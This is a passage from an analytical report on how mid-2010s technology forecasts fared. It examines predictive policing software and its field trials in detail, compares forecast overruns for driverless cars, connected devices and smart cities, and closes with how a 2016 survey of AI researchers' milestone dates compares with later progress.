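| Strom, 2014 | US agencies with at least 250 officers | 28% | A further 22% within two years |
| CLOSUP, 2024 | Michigan local governments | 2% | 17% likely |
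| WCMU, 2025 | Michigan sheriffs and police chiefs | 3% | Not given |

The Michigan figures come from CLOSUP's *Likelihood of using predictive policing tools* and a public radio report on the university's later survey (WCMU, 2025). If agencies had carried out the plans they reported in Strom's survey, about 19% would have had the software by 2016. Michigan was still far below that nine years later, though one state is a limited test and most of its agencies are small. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the officials did not know whether their police were likely to adopt such tools.

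Amnesty International's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 British police forces that had used software to forecast where crime would happen, and 11 that had used it to forecast who would commit it. The count includes forces that had tried a system and dropped it.

Counts of police departments that bought predictive software can overstate its use. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid PredPol $20,500 for a first year and $15,500 for an extension, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*. Over ten months, officers entered 129 of the 23,760 areas the software flagged, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted areas.

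The "predictive policing" label has also gone out of fashion, which makes adoption harder to count, and the original forecast may still come true under another name. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, said at a National Academies workshop that prediction tools may soon come built into the programs police already use, whether or not departments choose them (*Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2024). *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (Spitler, 2026) reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, assures police that the platform it sells them can pinpoint likely crime locations. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports that AI increasingly shapes where American officers patrol.

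### How the aftershock model ranks squares

Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed PredPol from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to The Markup (2021). An earthquake temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, and some property crimes follow a similar pattern, perhaps because burglars return to streets where they have succeeded.

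The model divides a city into squares of about 500 feet by 500 feet and estimates a crime rate for each:

rate now = background rate + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

The background rate reflects how much crime the square has in the long run. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. The software estimates these from past reports, ranks the squares and prints the highest-ranked ones for each shift.

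Suppose θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Square A has a background rate of 0.010 burglaries a day and had a burglary yesterday. Square B has a background rate of 0.020 and no recent burglaries. Yesterday's burglary adds 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−0.1) = 0.027 to A's rate, which brings it to 0.037, above B's. Eleven days after the burglary, the extra risk has fallen to 0.010 and the two squares are level, after which B moves ahead.

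How much this improves on an ordinary crime map depends on how much one crime raises the risk of another nearby. Earlier research by Ratcliffe, which the National Academies workshop discussed, found that for two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another within 400 feet was 33% more likely. If a block normally had a 1% chance of a shooting in any two weeks, a shooting nearby would raise that chance to 1.3%. A block with twice the usual long-run rate would still be a better place to send a patrol.

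### The developers' own test

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) compared the aftershock model with professional crime analysts, who used their own intelligence and hot-spot maps, in three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did.

"Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing" (2015) is the best evidence that the software predicted crime better than people did, because it compared the software directly with working analysts in the field. However, some of the researchers had founded PredPol, and beating analysts does not show that the software would beat a simple count of past crimes in each square, which costs almost nothing.

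### Plainfield and the base rate

The Markup later checked the software independently, using its forecasts for Plainfield from 25 February to 18 December 2018. The police hardly ever acted on the forecasts, so patrols could not have distorted the test by deterring crime. The journalists removed the forecasts for squares that officers happened to visit, which left 23,631. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that square during that shift. Fewer than 100 were correct, a success rate below 0.5%.

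That number is hard to judge without knowing how often a randomly chosen square would have succeeded. In ten months Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the types the software forecast, or just over one a day. The software made 80 forecasts a day, so most of them were bound to fail.

The Markup's counts allow a rough calculation for robberies and aggravated assaults. It matched crimes to squares 600 feet on a side, and Plainfield covers about six square miles, which is about 465 such squares. Police recorded 139 of these crimes over 297 days, or 7,128 hours. Each shift lasted 11.25 hours. The expected number of crimes in one random square during one shift is therefore:

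(139 ÷ 465) × (11.25 ÷ 7,128) = 0.00047, or about 0.05%

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that a forecast matched | 20 | 8 |
| Success rate of the forecasts | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Expected success rate of a random square | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Forecasts compared with random squares | About 12 times better | 2 or 3 times better |

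For robberies and assaults, the software made 32 successful forecasts, compared with about three expected from random squares. Even perfect forecasts could not have scored much higher than 5%, because there were 5,722 forecasts and only 139 crimes, each of which could match two forecasts when shifts overlapped. The Markup's verdict that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map is therefore too harsh for robberies and assaults. It is closer to the truth for burglaries, although victims often discover a burglary hours later, so the recorded time may be wrong.

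A list of the blocks with the most crime is a tougher comparison for the software than random picking. The Markup cites research in Seattle, where half of all reported crime over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the blocks. Picking at random from those blocks would find crime about 11 times as often as picking from the whole city (0.50 ÷ 0.045). The two cities and the mix of crimes differ, but 11 is close enough to the software's 12 in Plainfield to suggest that such a list might have done about as well there.

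Police officers in Elgin, Illinois, made the same complaint. Their chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that they thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. When the department raised its concerns, the company replied that the product might not be very effective in places with little crime. Elgin has about twice Plainfield's population, so that warning would have ruled out a large share of American towns.

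The forecasts' long time windows also limited their use. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, objected that the forecasts were meant to put officers in the right place at the right time, and a window of more than 11 hours doesn't do that. An officer who stood in a predicted square for the whole shift would have encountered a robbery or assault about once in 180 shifts.

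### Whether it reduced crime

A correct forecast prevents crime only if officers respond to it effectively. Kent Police, one of the forces in the developers' trial, stopped using PredPol in 2018 after about five years. A superintendent said PredPol had a good record of predicting where crimes would happen, but that it was harder to show that it had reduced crime.

In that trial, officers received the model's maps on some randomly chosen days and analysts' maps on others. Patrols that followed the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no statistically significant effect. That is encouraging, but two effects of almost the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

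Shreveport, Louisiana, ran an independent trial in 2012 using its own model instead of PredPol. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, describes how the police paired districts with similar crime levels and randomly assigned three to use forecasts and three to carry on as usual for seven months. The forecast districts received maps of blocks with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the coming month. Both groups used overtime patrols, but the control districts sent theirs to places where crimes had already clustered. The trial therefore compared the forecasts with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which most other studies did not do.

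Property crime fell in both groups compared with the year before. The drop was about 16 crimes larger in the forecast group, but the standard error was 54, so the difference could easily have been chance. The trial was also too small to settle the question, because crime would have had to fall by about 30% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

In two of the three forecast districts, property crime was 35% lower than in the matched control districts over the first four months, when one commander was putting a lot of overtime into the scheme. Monthly hours on the scheme then fell by more than 60%, and in the last three months those districts did worse than their controls. The RAND researchers treat the early difference with caution because they found it by searching the data afterwards, and because equally large gaps had appeared between the two groups in earlier years,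 when there were no forecasts.

RAND's interviews give a more convincing explanation for the null result. The marked blocks barely changed from month to month, and officers looking at new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued having time to talk to residents and gather information, for which a plain map would have worked just as well.

Ratcliffe and colleagues ran a larger trial in Philadelphia with HunchLab, a rival to PredPol. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In one, officers simply heard about the predicted areas at roll call. In another, a marked police car patrolled only those areas, and in a third an unmarked car did so. The fourth group had no access to the software. The trial had two three-month phases, one for property crime and one for violent crime.

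Marked cars cut property crime in the predicted areas by 31%, and by 40% over the eight hours after the patrol. Nothing else the trial tested produced a meaningful reduction. The 31% reduction is the most favourable independent result for predictive policing, but the predicted squares were so small, and had so few crimes, that the trial had little power to tell a real effect from chance. Ratcliffe and colleagues also thought the reduction was probably too small to change property crime across a district or the city.

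The design also can't separate the software's effect from the car's, because the marked-car districts had both forecasts and a dedicated car, while the control districts had neither. A car sent to the worst squares on an ordinary crime map might have done just as well. The districts that had forecasts without a dedicated car come closest to testing the information alone, and it made no meaningful difference there.

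The National Academies workshop heard about a review of 161 studies by Lee, Bradford and Posch. Only six studies tested a forecast in the field with a comparison strong enough to earn the reviewers' top grades. The other 155 used past data to check how accurate predictions would have been. The six include Shreveport and Philadelphia, but not the developers' trial. Several of them did not test crime-forecasting software, including one that used hospital records to direct police and cameras to violent places and another that targeted traffic crashes. The evidence is therefore stronger for putting police in the right places than for buying software to choose those places.

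### Forecasting people

Some departments tried to forecast who would be involved in crime. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, first compiled in 2013, ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot, using arrest records and links to previous victims. The first version had 426 names. In the following year, three of the city's 405 homicide victims were on it.

Three of the 426 people on the list were killed, a rate of 0.7%, compared with an average of 0.015% among Chicago's roughly 2.7 million residents. People on the list were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be killed, though three deaths are too few to make that ratio precise. The list did identify people in real danger, but it was still nearly useless for preventing murder across the city because 402 of the 405 victims were not on it.

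Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not, and found that those listed were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Hollywood told the workshop that a simple risk level gave officers too little information to choose a suitable response, and that the police department never properly integrated the list into its work.

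Los Angeles used a cruder system, Operation LASER, which gave people five points for certain offences or gang ties and one point for each contact with the police. Officers then sought out people with high scores, which produced more contacts and higher scores. Some people on the list had no points, and many had never been arrested for a violent or gun-related crime.

Focused deterrence, a related approach, has a better record. Police identify people at high risk and work with community groups to offer them help, while warning them of closer attention if the violence continues. Thomas Abt, a researcher on violence reduction, told the workshop that 19 of 24 evaluations had found noteworthy falls in crime. None of the 24 was a randomised trial. Abt presented focused deterrence as a predictive approach, but warned that labelling all data-driven policing "predictive policing" could undermine programmes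 backed by good evidence.

### Bias and the company's reply

A 2021 investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's forecasts for 38 American cities and counties fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. Vendors had presented forecasting as a way to make policing more objective. Ferguson told Gizmodo that nobody had done such an analysis before, although departments had been paying for the technology for a decade. Lipton (2020) reported in *Policing by algorithm* that none of more than 50 agencies surveyed said they had examined whether their data-driven approach worked.

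PredPol objected that the analysis used reports found on the internet, but accepted that its software appeared to have generated them. It also said the software used crimes that victims had reported and no information about race.

The second point is partly right. Patrols create many of the records for drug offences, so forecasts based on those records would send officers back to where they had already been looking. This is less of a problem for burglary and car theft, which are mostly reported by victims. But leaving out race does not make the forecasts neutral, because where people live is closely linked to race in American cities. A 2012 federal report also found that Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report a crime than white and richer ones, so their neighbourhoods would show more crime in the data even if actual crime were equal.

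The uneven pattern shows who would be affected by false alarms, but it doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong, since crime is also spread unevenly. In Plainfield more than 99 forecasts in 100 matched no reported crime, and criminologist David Weisburd warned that sending police to places without crime can do harm. In the 11 departments that shared arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had flagged them that day. That weakens the claim that individual forecasts led to more arrests and suggests that officers took little notice of the forecasts.

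### How the programmes ended

Los Angeles ended Operation LASER in 2019 after the police commission's inspector general found no strong evidence that the programme had reduced crime, and criticised it as inconsistent and lacking accountability. The police department stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Its chief, Michel Moore, attributed the decision to the pandemic's effect on the budget, though campaigners had opposed the software for years.

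Chicago stopped using its list in late 2019. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported that the scores were unreliable and counted arrests that never led to convictions. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, suspended the software in 2017 and in June 2020 became the first American city to ban predictive policing.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and moved towards selling tools for managing patrols. When it pitched to the police in San Ramon, California, only the most expensive of three packages included automated patrol guidance, and the department chose the cheapest. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and had bought HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

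### New laws and new plans

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement that rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban largely does not apply to place-based software such as PredPol's.

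Because the ban includes the word "solely", a system like Chicago's list might escape it if an officer made the final decision. The list drew on arrest records, which a police force could describe as facts linked to crime.

Other governments are still planning predictive systems. Argentina's security ministry set up a unit in 2024 to use machine learning to predict crimes. In August 2025 the British government announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales, which it said would be fully operational by 2030. The map is meant to predict where violence, theft and antisocial behaviour will happen, using data from police, councils and social services. The government put £4 million into prototypes.

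The British plan sets a deadline for a working map, but that deadline could be met even if crime did not fall. Introducing the map in randomly chosen areas first, while the others use ordinary hot-spot maps, would directly test whether the forecasts help.

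## What the forecasts got wrong in common, and who did better

Forecasters in all four fields promised results that did not arrive by the dates they gave, but their forecasts went wrong at different stages. In the table's last column, "benefit" means people used the technology but gained less from it than forecast.

| Subject | Typical forecast | Outcome | Overrun ratio | Where the miss lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
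| Driverless cars, company dates | Rides or cars for the public by 2017–2021 | Taxis in about 20 cities at the end of 2025; no driverless car on sale | At least 2.0 (median of ten promises) | Deployment for taxis; capability for cars that go anywhere |
| Driverless cars, sales | 600,000 sold in 2025 | 4,000 to 8,000 taxis added | None, but 75 to 150 times too high | Deployment and adoption |
| Connected devices | 50 billion by 2020 | 21.3 billion | 2.0 to 2.3, if the total gets there in 2030–2033 | Adoption |
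| Smart new towns | 40,000 residents in Masdar City by 2016 | About 6,000 | 2.4, if finished in 2030 | Deployment and adoption |
| Smart-city programmes | 100 Indian cities in five years | 97% of a revised project list after almost eleven | At least 2.2 | Deployment, and benefit where auditors looked |
| Predictive policing, use | 70% of surveyed departments within two to five years | 3% of Michigan police chiefs and sheriffs in 2025 | At least 2.2, if Michigan is typical | Adoption |
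| Predictive policing, effect | Less crime | One clear fall in independent trials, from marked cars in Philadelphia | No date given | Benefit |

The technology was the main obstacle only for the car that can drive anywhere. In the other cases, engineers had something that worked by the forecast date or soon after, and the difficulty was offering it to the public, finding buyers or benefiting from it.

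The ratios cluster around 2, partly because of when the forecasts were checked. Any five-year forecast from 2015 that is still unfulfilled has a ratio of at least 2.2. Events that have happened are better evidence. The services that Google, Baidu and GM eventually opened took between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as promised, while Honda's much smaller promise took 1.3 times as long. Doubling the time each company forecast would have come fairly close for the services that eventually opened, but the rest have still not arrived.

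### Who did better

Engineers who stated the limits of their claims and the one declared sceptic made the most accurate forecasts, and market researchers and sellers made the least accurate. It is much clearer who did worst than who did best, because there were few good forecasters and people remember them partly for being right.

Market researchers have the worst record on driverless cars. Five of their forecasts of sales or fleets have reached their target dates, and all five were too high, by factors from about 12 to 2,750. On connected devices they did no better than the companies selling the equipment. Seven forecasts for 2020 from research firms and an investment bank were too high by a median factor of at least 1.8, and six from Ericsson, Cisco, Intel and IBM were too high by a median factor of 1.9. Machina Research came within 10% of the actual figure, although it had the same incentive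 as other research firms to forecast a large market. These firms sell reports to the industries they measure, and large markets make better headlines.

In the median of ten promises, driverless cars took at least twice as long to arrive as sellers had said. In Agrawal and colleagues' larger set of company forecasts, the median forecast was 4.5 years for cars that people could buy (20 forecasts), 3.5 years for ride and delivery services (10) and only 1.5 years for the underlying technology (6). A near date helps a company attract investors and customers, and a company that misses its date can announce another, as Tesla did.

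Officials made only about four forecasts that can be checked, and these were really plans. Philip Hammond's target for British roads and India's five-year mission both have ratios of at least 2.2. Anthony Foxx did better with a vague claim about driverless cars all over the world. American police chiefs seem to have greatly overestimated even their own purchases, although the later surveys covered different agencies. Officials wanted to attract industry or secure funding, and they could often leave the consequences to a successor. Hammond, for example, left office two years before his target date.

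The crowd forecasters in the second Wharton tournament had no product to sell and competed only for a place on a leaderboard, but their initial forecasts were too optimistic on six of eight questions about driverless cars, none of which looked more than a year ahead. They were too pessimistic about Waymo's early launch, apparently because they answered the question's headline and not its detailed wording. Members of the public in the international surveys had even less at stake, and their median answer, that most cars would drive themselves by 2030, is almost certain to be wrong.

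Paul Christiano lost his bets, but his overrun ratio of about 1.4 was better than most companies', and his second forecast was nearly exact. Two forecasts by one person can't show that betting makes people accurate, but betting did make him specify what would count as a correct forecast.

Todd Litman, who had nothing to sell, is the main example of a planner who reasoned from past technologies. Most of his dates fall between the 2030s and the 2070s, so his record so far is that he correctly expected little by now. His method can also be too pessimistic, as it was about electric cars. Which past technology a forecaster chooses matters more than whether they consult the past, since optimists who expected driverless cars to spread like smartphones were also using history.

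Steven Shladover and Gill Pratt both said in 2016 that cars limited to certain areas would arrive within about a decade and that cars able to go anywhere were still far off. Those are among the best forecasts of the period. Two years later John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, went further and said that a car able to drive in any conditions without help would never exist, as Agrawal and colleagues note. Expertise alone doesn't explain the good results, since Chris Urmson was as expert as anyone when he gave his 2015 dates. In two national surveys of technology experts, in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, those who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be more optimistic than those who rated themselves somewhat less knowledgeable (Doos, Packer, Ward and colleagues, 2016, *Past speculations of the future*). Shladover and Pratt differed from Urmson in saying where the cars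 would not work.

Brooks, the declared sceptic, made four predictions about taxi services that can now be judged. Three were right and one was too pessimistic by about eight years. He scores himself in public, which gives him a strong incentive to be careful. But he also has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and that may be part of why he has resisted marking the fourth prediction wrong. The three correct predictions were "no earlier than" forecasts, which count for less than accurate dates would.

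### Errors that recur

In all four subjects, people mistook a working technology for a finished product, on evidence such as a smooth ride around Palo Alto or a good score on last year's crime data. Earlier forecasters had allowed time for the work in between. Agrawal and colleagues found six forecasts from 1967 to 1997 about automated highways, on which roads and cars would share the driving. On average, the forecasters expected the technology to work in about 7 years and to be on sale in about 30. Forecasts for Level 4 cars made after 2010 averaged 6.5 years until the technology worked and 4.3 years until people could use it, even though it has to work before people can use it. The two averages come from different forecasters, with only two forecasts in one set and seven in the other, but people naming a launch date still seem to have skipped the question of when the technology would work.

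Another mistake was to extend a growth curve without asking who would buy, as Dave Evans of Cisco did with internet routing data. Extrapolation can still work with the right data. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that quantitative methods were the best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. Evans's data didn't measure people's reasons to connect a device. A curve of past sales would have been a better guide, and Litman's curves for air bags and automatic gearboxes were closer to that.

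Forecasters also left out institutions and budgets. Police forces in India had not connected their cameras to the new control rooms, Columbus's grant ended, and officers in Plainfield ignored the software their department had bought. None of these failures was technical, so studying the product would not have revealed them, but a procurement officer could probably have predicted all three.

Copying made a few numbers look like a consensus. "Fifty billion devices" and "10 million self-driving cars" each began with one or two organisations and were then repeated without their definitions. Forecasts that were not copied can also share a mistake. Agrawal and colleagues found eleven forecasts of driverless cars' share of all vehicles, and most agreed on roughly 10–25% by 2030. A tenth of America's passenger vehicles would be about 25 million, but Waymo had around 3,800 in September 2026. The mistake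 then spreads into other calculations. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) cites a 2021 review that found economic studies tended to assume far too rapid a rollout and so overstated the gains.

Finally, people reinterpreted forecasts after the fact. Ericsson's manager called 50 billion a vision, and India's minister said that the Smart Cities Mission had never aimed to develop whole cities. Critics did this too, as when Brooks cited the help that remote staff give driverless taxis. Some of this is honest, since a forecaster in 2012 could not have foreseen every form the technology would take. Writing down in advance how a forecast will be judged limits the problem, provided that people read the criteria.

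### How other technology forecasts have fared

The best-known test concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Anthony Wiener and Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist. It listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 eight technical experts independently graded each forecast on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction" down to "what were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was in the top two, and about 45 of the 100 were. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that about 80% were accurate in computers and communications, and no more than 50% in any of the eight other fields. The judges rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly and gave some of their lowest marks to human hibernation.

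Kahn and Wiener were far too confident in their forecasts. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) worked out how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They would also accept odds of up to five to one on a separate list of "less likely" innovations, which implies a probability of 83%, so their confidence in the main list must have been higher. If they gave all 100 forecasts a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25.

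Forecasts did better in a second test. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 statements about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a war novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

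In both studies, forecasts of information technology were more accurate than forecasts of physical technology. Connected devices and crime software should therefore have been easy to forecast, and driverless cars, which also have to move safely on roads, somewhat harder. Yet the best-known forecast of connected devices, 50 billion, was more than twice the actual number. This mismatch is mostly due to what the judges were asked to score. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as achieved if, in any developed country, it had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use even as an experiment. By that rule "driverless taxis by 2020" was correct, because Waymo had opened in Phoenix, and so was "police will have crime-forecasting software". They chose this rule because adoption depends on markets and politics as well as on technology. The high scores are therefore evidence of how well people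 forecast what technology can do, which the mid-2010s forecasters rarely got wrong.

Some features of the military study probably make the forecasters look better than they were. Kott and Perconti worked for the Army's research laboratory, which has a use for long-range forecasts. They dropped statements too vague to judge and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call profound. But they also deleted the forecasters' caveats, which made the test harder.

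Fye and colleagues used a much stricter rule, under which an event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year (an overrun ratio between 0.7 and 1.3). According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, and only 14% of longer ones. None of the ten company promises about driverless cars passes on a strict reading, and at most three (Brin's, Urmson's and Nissan's) pass on a generous one, which would be a little below the rate for forecasts of up to ten years.

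Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that technology arrives late. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* makes a similar point with mobile phones and computers, whose success sometimes surprised even their inventors and promoters. Driverless cars and smart cities were heavily promoted, and people who audit old forecasts tend to choose such subjects, so their samples contain many late arrivals. Doubling the predicted wait is a reasonable correction when a seller has publicised the date, but there is much less support for doing so with a technology that nobody is talking about.

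*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) examined 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine, *Technology Review*, named between 2001 and 2005 and expected to have a profound effect on the economy. By about 2015, only four had annual sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies the magazine never listed had also passed that mark, led by smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk blames the editors' reliance on university researchers, who think in terms of scientific fields, and recommends watching for products that become affordable as chips and internet connections improve. That approach would have helped forecasters spot smartphones, but it would have been little use for predicting when driverless cars would arrive, which Funk lists among the technologies emerging in this way. Funk also judged the magazine's list too early.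 Natural language processing, one of its 2001 choices, had sales that Funk put at $1–5 billion, and it has since produced the chatbot.

Funk reports a success rate of 10%, Albright 45%, Fye 14–39%, and Kott and Perconti 76%. These numbers can't be ranked because each comes from a different test of success. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for such studies for a philanthropic funder and found it hard to learn much from them. Forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were and had little reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts, and nobody had recorded what an ordinary educated person would have guessed at the time. Without that last figure, we can't tell whether a score of 76% reflects insight or easy questions. The same problem applies to the forecasters who did well on driverless cars, except where there is a record of what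 others believed, as with Brooks and Christiano.

### Experts who were too sure

Overconfidence can make forecasts too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In 2009–10 seven energy experts gave probability ranges for the cost of solar electricity in 2030. By 2019 the price was already 3.2 to 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, lower than any of the seven had thought possible for 2030. M. Granger Morgan, a risk analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, takes this example from a 2021 paper he wrote with Savage, Davis and Fischhoff. Morgan also points to 21 studies that asked people more than 10,000 questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer. The answer fell outside the range far more than 2% of the time.

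Savage and colleagues proposed a remedy for the neglect of institutions and buyers. Technical experts make a forecast, people who understand adoption and public policy add their judgement, and the two groups go back and forth. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Wider ranges are an improvement when people are too sure, but a wide range can still be in the wrong place, and the pilot could not test whether these were. The method should at least have made smart-city forecasters consider who would pay for repairs.

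### The base rate for projects that need construction

Masdar City, Songdo and India's control rooms and water pipes are construction projects, so they can be compared with a large set of past projects. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has collected results for more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both, and fewer than 1% met their budget and schedule and also delivered the promised benefits. Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner, in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), said just under half kept to budget and about 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule. By his figures, more than four in five of the projects that kept to budget were late.

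A forecaster who knew only that a smart town involved roads, drains and buildings should therefore have expected it to be late, and its lateness is little evidence about sensors or software. These percentages don't measure how late projects usually are, so they can't be used to calculate an overrun ratio to compare with Masdar's 2.4.

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares the estimated and actual costs and benefits of 2,062 public investments of eight types. On average, rail projects cost 40% more than planned and attracted 34% fewer passengers, while rapid bus lines delivered 58% less benefit than planned. Roads cost 24% more than planned and dams 85% more, though roads, bridges and power plants delivered roughly the benefits that planners had expected. Planners did not overestimate the average cost of any type, and their estimates did not improve over 86 years.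 About one in five projects made up for their extra cost with unexpected popularity, such as a German light-rail line that went 78% over budget but exceeded its forecast of benefits by 158%.

Flyvbjerg and Bester note that bias can arise without dishonesty. If governments approve only the projects that look good on paper, they will approve many whose costs happened to be underestimated, even if every planner was honest and right on average. Similarly, if a dozen analysts make honest guesses about the number of connected devices and the press prints the largest, the public sees an inflated forecast even though no analyst exaggerated. Matt Hatton recalled that the forecast of 50 billion devices got the headlines because it was the largest.

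## What forecasters of the same years said about AI itself

Some mid-2010s forecasts about AI were too early, but the largest errors were dates that turned out to be decades too late. If people in those years had simply been too optimistic about technology, their AI forecasts should have been too early as well.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the best record of what AI researchers expected at the time. Its survey closed in June 2016, seven weeks before Ford announced its 2021 car. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Most worked in universities, so few had a product to sell. Respondents had somewhat less experience in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1), but the two groups were otherwise similar.

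Each person gave forecasts for four tasks, picked at random from a list of 32. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could have done it within a year of deciding to, so these were forecasts of capability, not of deployment or adoption.

The survey asked half the respondents for the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half for the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats should have produced the same dates, but they did not. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, reports that the first half expected even odds of a machine writing a good high-school history essay by 2023. The second half's answers put even odds at 2036. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and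 averaged the curves, which put even odds at 2026.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a much bigger difference. One group of researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Another group first considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then estimated that machines could do every job in 122 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every job no later than they can do every task. Perhaps thinking about a particular job, such as a surgeon's, brings to mind difficulties that "every task" does not.

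### Ten milestones, ten years on

The table uses the averaged dates. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 tasks in February 2023, and the blogger Scott Alexander did the same later that year in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Date with a 50% chance | What happened | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Done in 2021 | 0.6 |
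| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Done in 2023 | 0.7 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not by early 2023; probably soon after | About 1 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | Done by 2026 | At most 0.3 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, but disputed | 0.2, if it counts |
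| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2049 | Unsettled | None yet |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | Not by 2023 | None yet |
| Do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 | At least 1.2 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Not by 2023 | At least 2.3 |

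The researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. By September 2026 they were solving 94% of FrontierMath, a set of problems much harder than those in the Putnam competition (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That month AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million reward, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

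It is less clear whether this meets the survey's wording on research mathematics, because the survey required machines to work "routinely and autonomously" and to choose the theorems themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, predicted in January 2026 that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by the summer she thought the prediction had failed, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Even if a clear answer took ten years, the date forecast in 2016 would still be more than 20 years too late.

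Two other rows are hard to judge because of the questions behind them. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, two months before the survey opened, but it had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The Go question was therefore about learning from few examples, and a laboratory that can already win at Go has little reason to work on that. For the bestseller question, nobody can tell whether a novel is "good enough" for the list without selling it, and readers may avoid a book they know a machine wrote.

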